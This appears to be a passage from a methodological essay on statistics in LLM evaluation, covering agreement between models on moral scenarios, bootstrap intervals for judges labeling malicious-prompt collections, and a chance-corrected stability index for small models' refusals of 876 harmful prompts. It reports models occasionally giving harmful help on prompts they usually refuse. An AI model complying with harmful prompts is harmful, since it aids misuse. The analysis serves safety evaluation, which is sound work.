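*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* compared five models' verdicts on 100 moral scenarios, with and without extended reasoning. Agreement between the models was nearly the same in both modes, with an alpha of 0.78 without reasoning and 0.79 with it. But on the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed without reasoning, the average number of pairs of models that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10 with reasoning, and alpha rose from 0.08 to 0.23.

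A test on the raw counts gave a p-value of 0.026, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05 but not significant after correction for the study's other tests. The paired bootstrap interval for the change in alpha ran from −0.05 to 0.36, which includes zero. The result is also doubtful because the researchers picked the scenarios with the most disagreement in the first mode, which made some increase in agreement likely in any second measurement.

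A narrow interval can also mislead. Young and Moody ran 2,000 bootstrap samples for each of their collections of malicious prompts. On the one-sided collections, kappa stayed close to 0 in nearly every sample, so sampling error can't explain why it was so far below the high raw agreement. But the bootstrap can only reuse prompts that are already in the collection. In RedCode, no prompt got more than one vote for "knowledge", so no bootstrap sample could contain a prompt with two or more. So the narrow interval doesn't show how well the judges would agree on a prompt that did ask for knowledge.

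Larger tests can produce reversals that are hard to dismiss as noise. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small models, 20 times each with different random sampling settings. A judge labeled each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Larsen's stability index is the share of a prompt's 20 responses that received the most common label for that prompt, averaged over prompts.

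The two Qwen models tied at 0.938, but one refused 92.5% of the time and the other 81.3%. If a model's labels didn't depend on the prompt, refusal would be the most common label for practically every prompt, and the index would equal the refusal rate. Larsen doesn't correct for this, so the last column is again a new calculation, showing how much of the distance from the refusal rate to 1 the index covers.

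| Model | Stability index | Refusal rate | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.965 | 78.5% | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.944 | 79.3% | 0.73 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.938 | 81.3% | 0.67 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 92.5% | 0.17 |

Larsen's bootstrap over prompts gives both Qwen models an interval of 0.929 to 0.946. With the refusal rates held fixed, correcting for chance changes this to 0.05 to 0.28 for Qwen 3 and 0.62 to 0.71 for Qwen 2.5. The refusal rates would also vary somewhat with other prompts, but probably not enough to close the gap between the two models.

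The corrected scores reflect two kinds of failure. At least two thirds of Qwen 2.5's non-refusals came on prompts it usually didn't refuse, so a single run would reveal most of the prompts it fails on. Qwen 3's non-refusals were probably in large part occasional lapses on prompts it usually refused. Its responses to more than a quarter of the prompts received at least two different labels over the 20 runs, and an evaluator would need many runs to find all of these prompts. But Qwen 3 also refused harmful prompts most often, despite having by far the lowest corrected score, so a developer who chose between the two by corrected consistency alone would pick Qwen 2.5, which gives harmful help more often.
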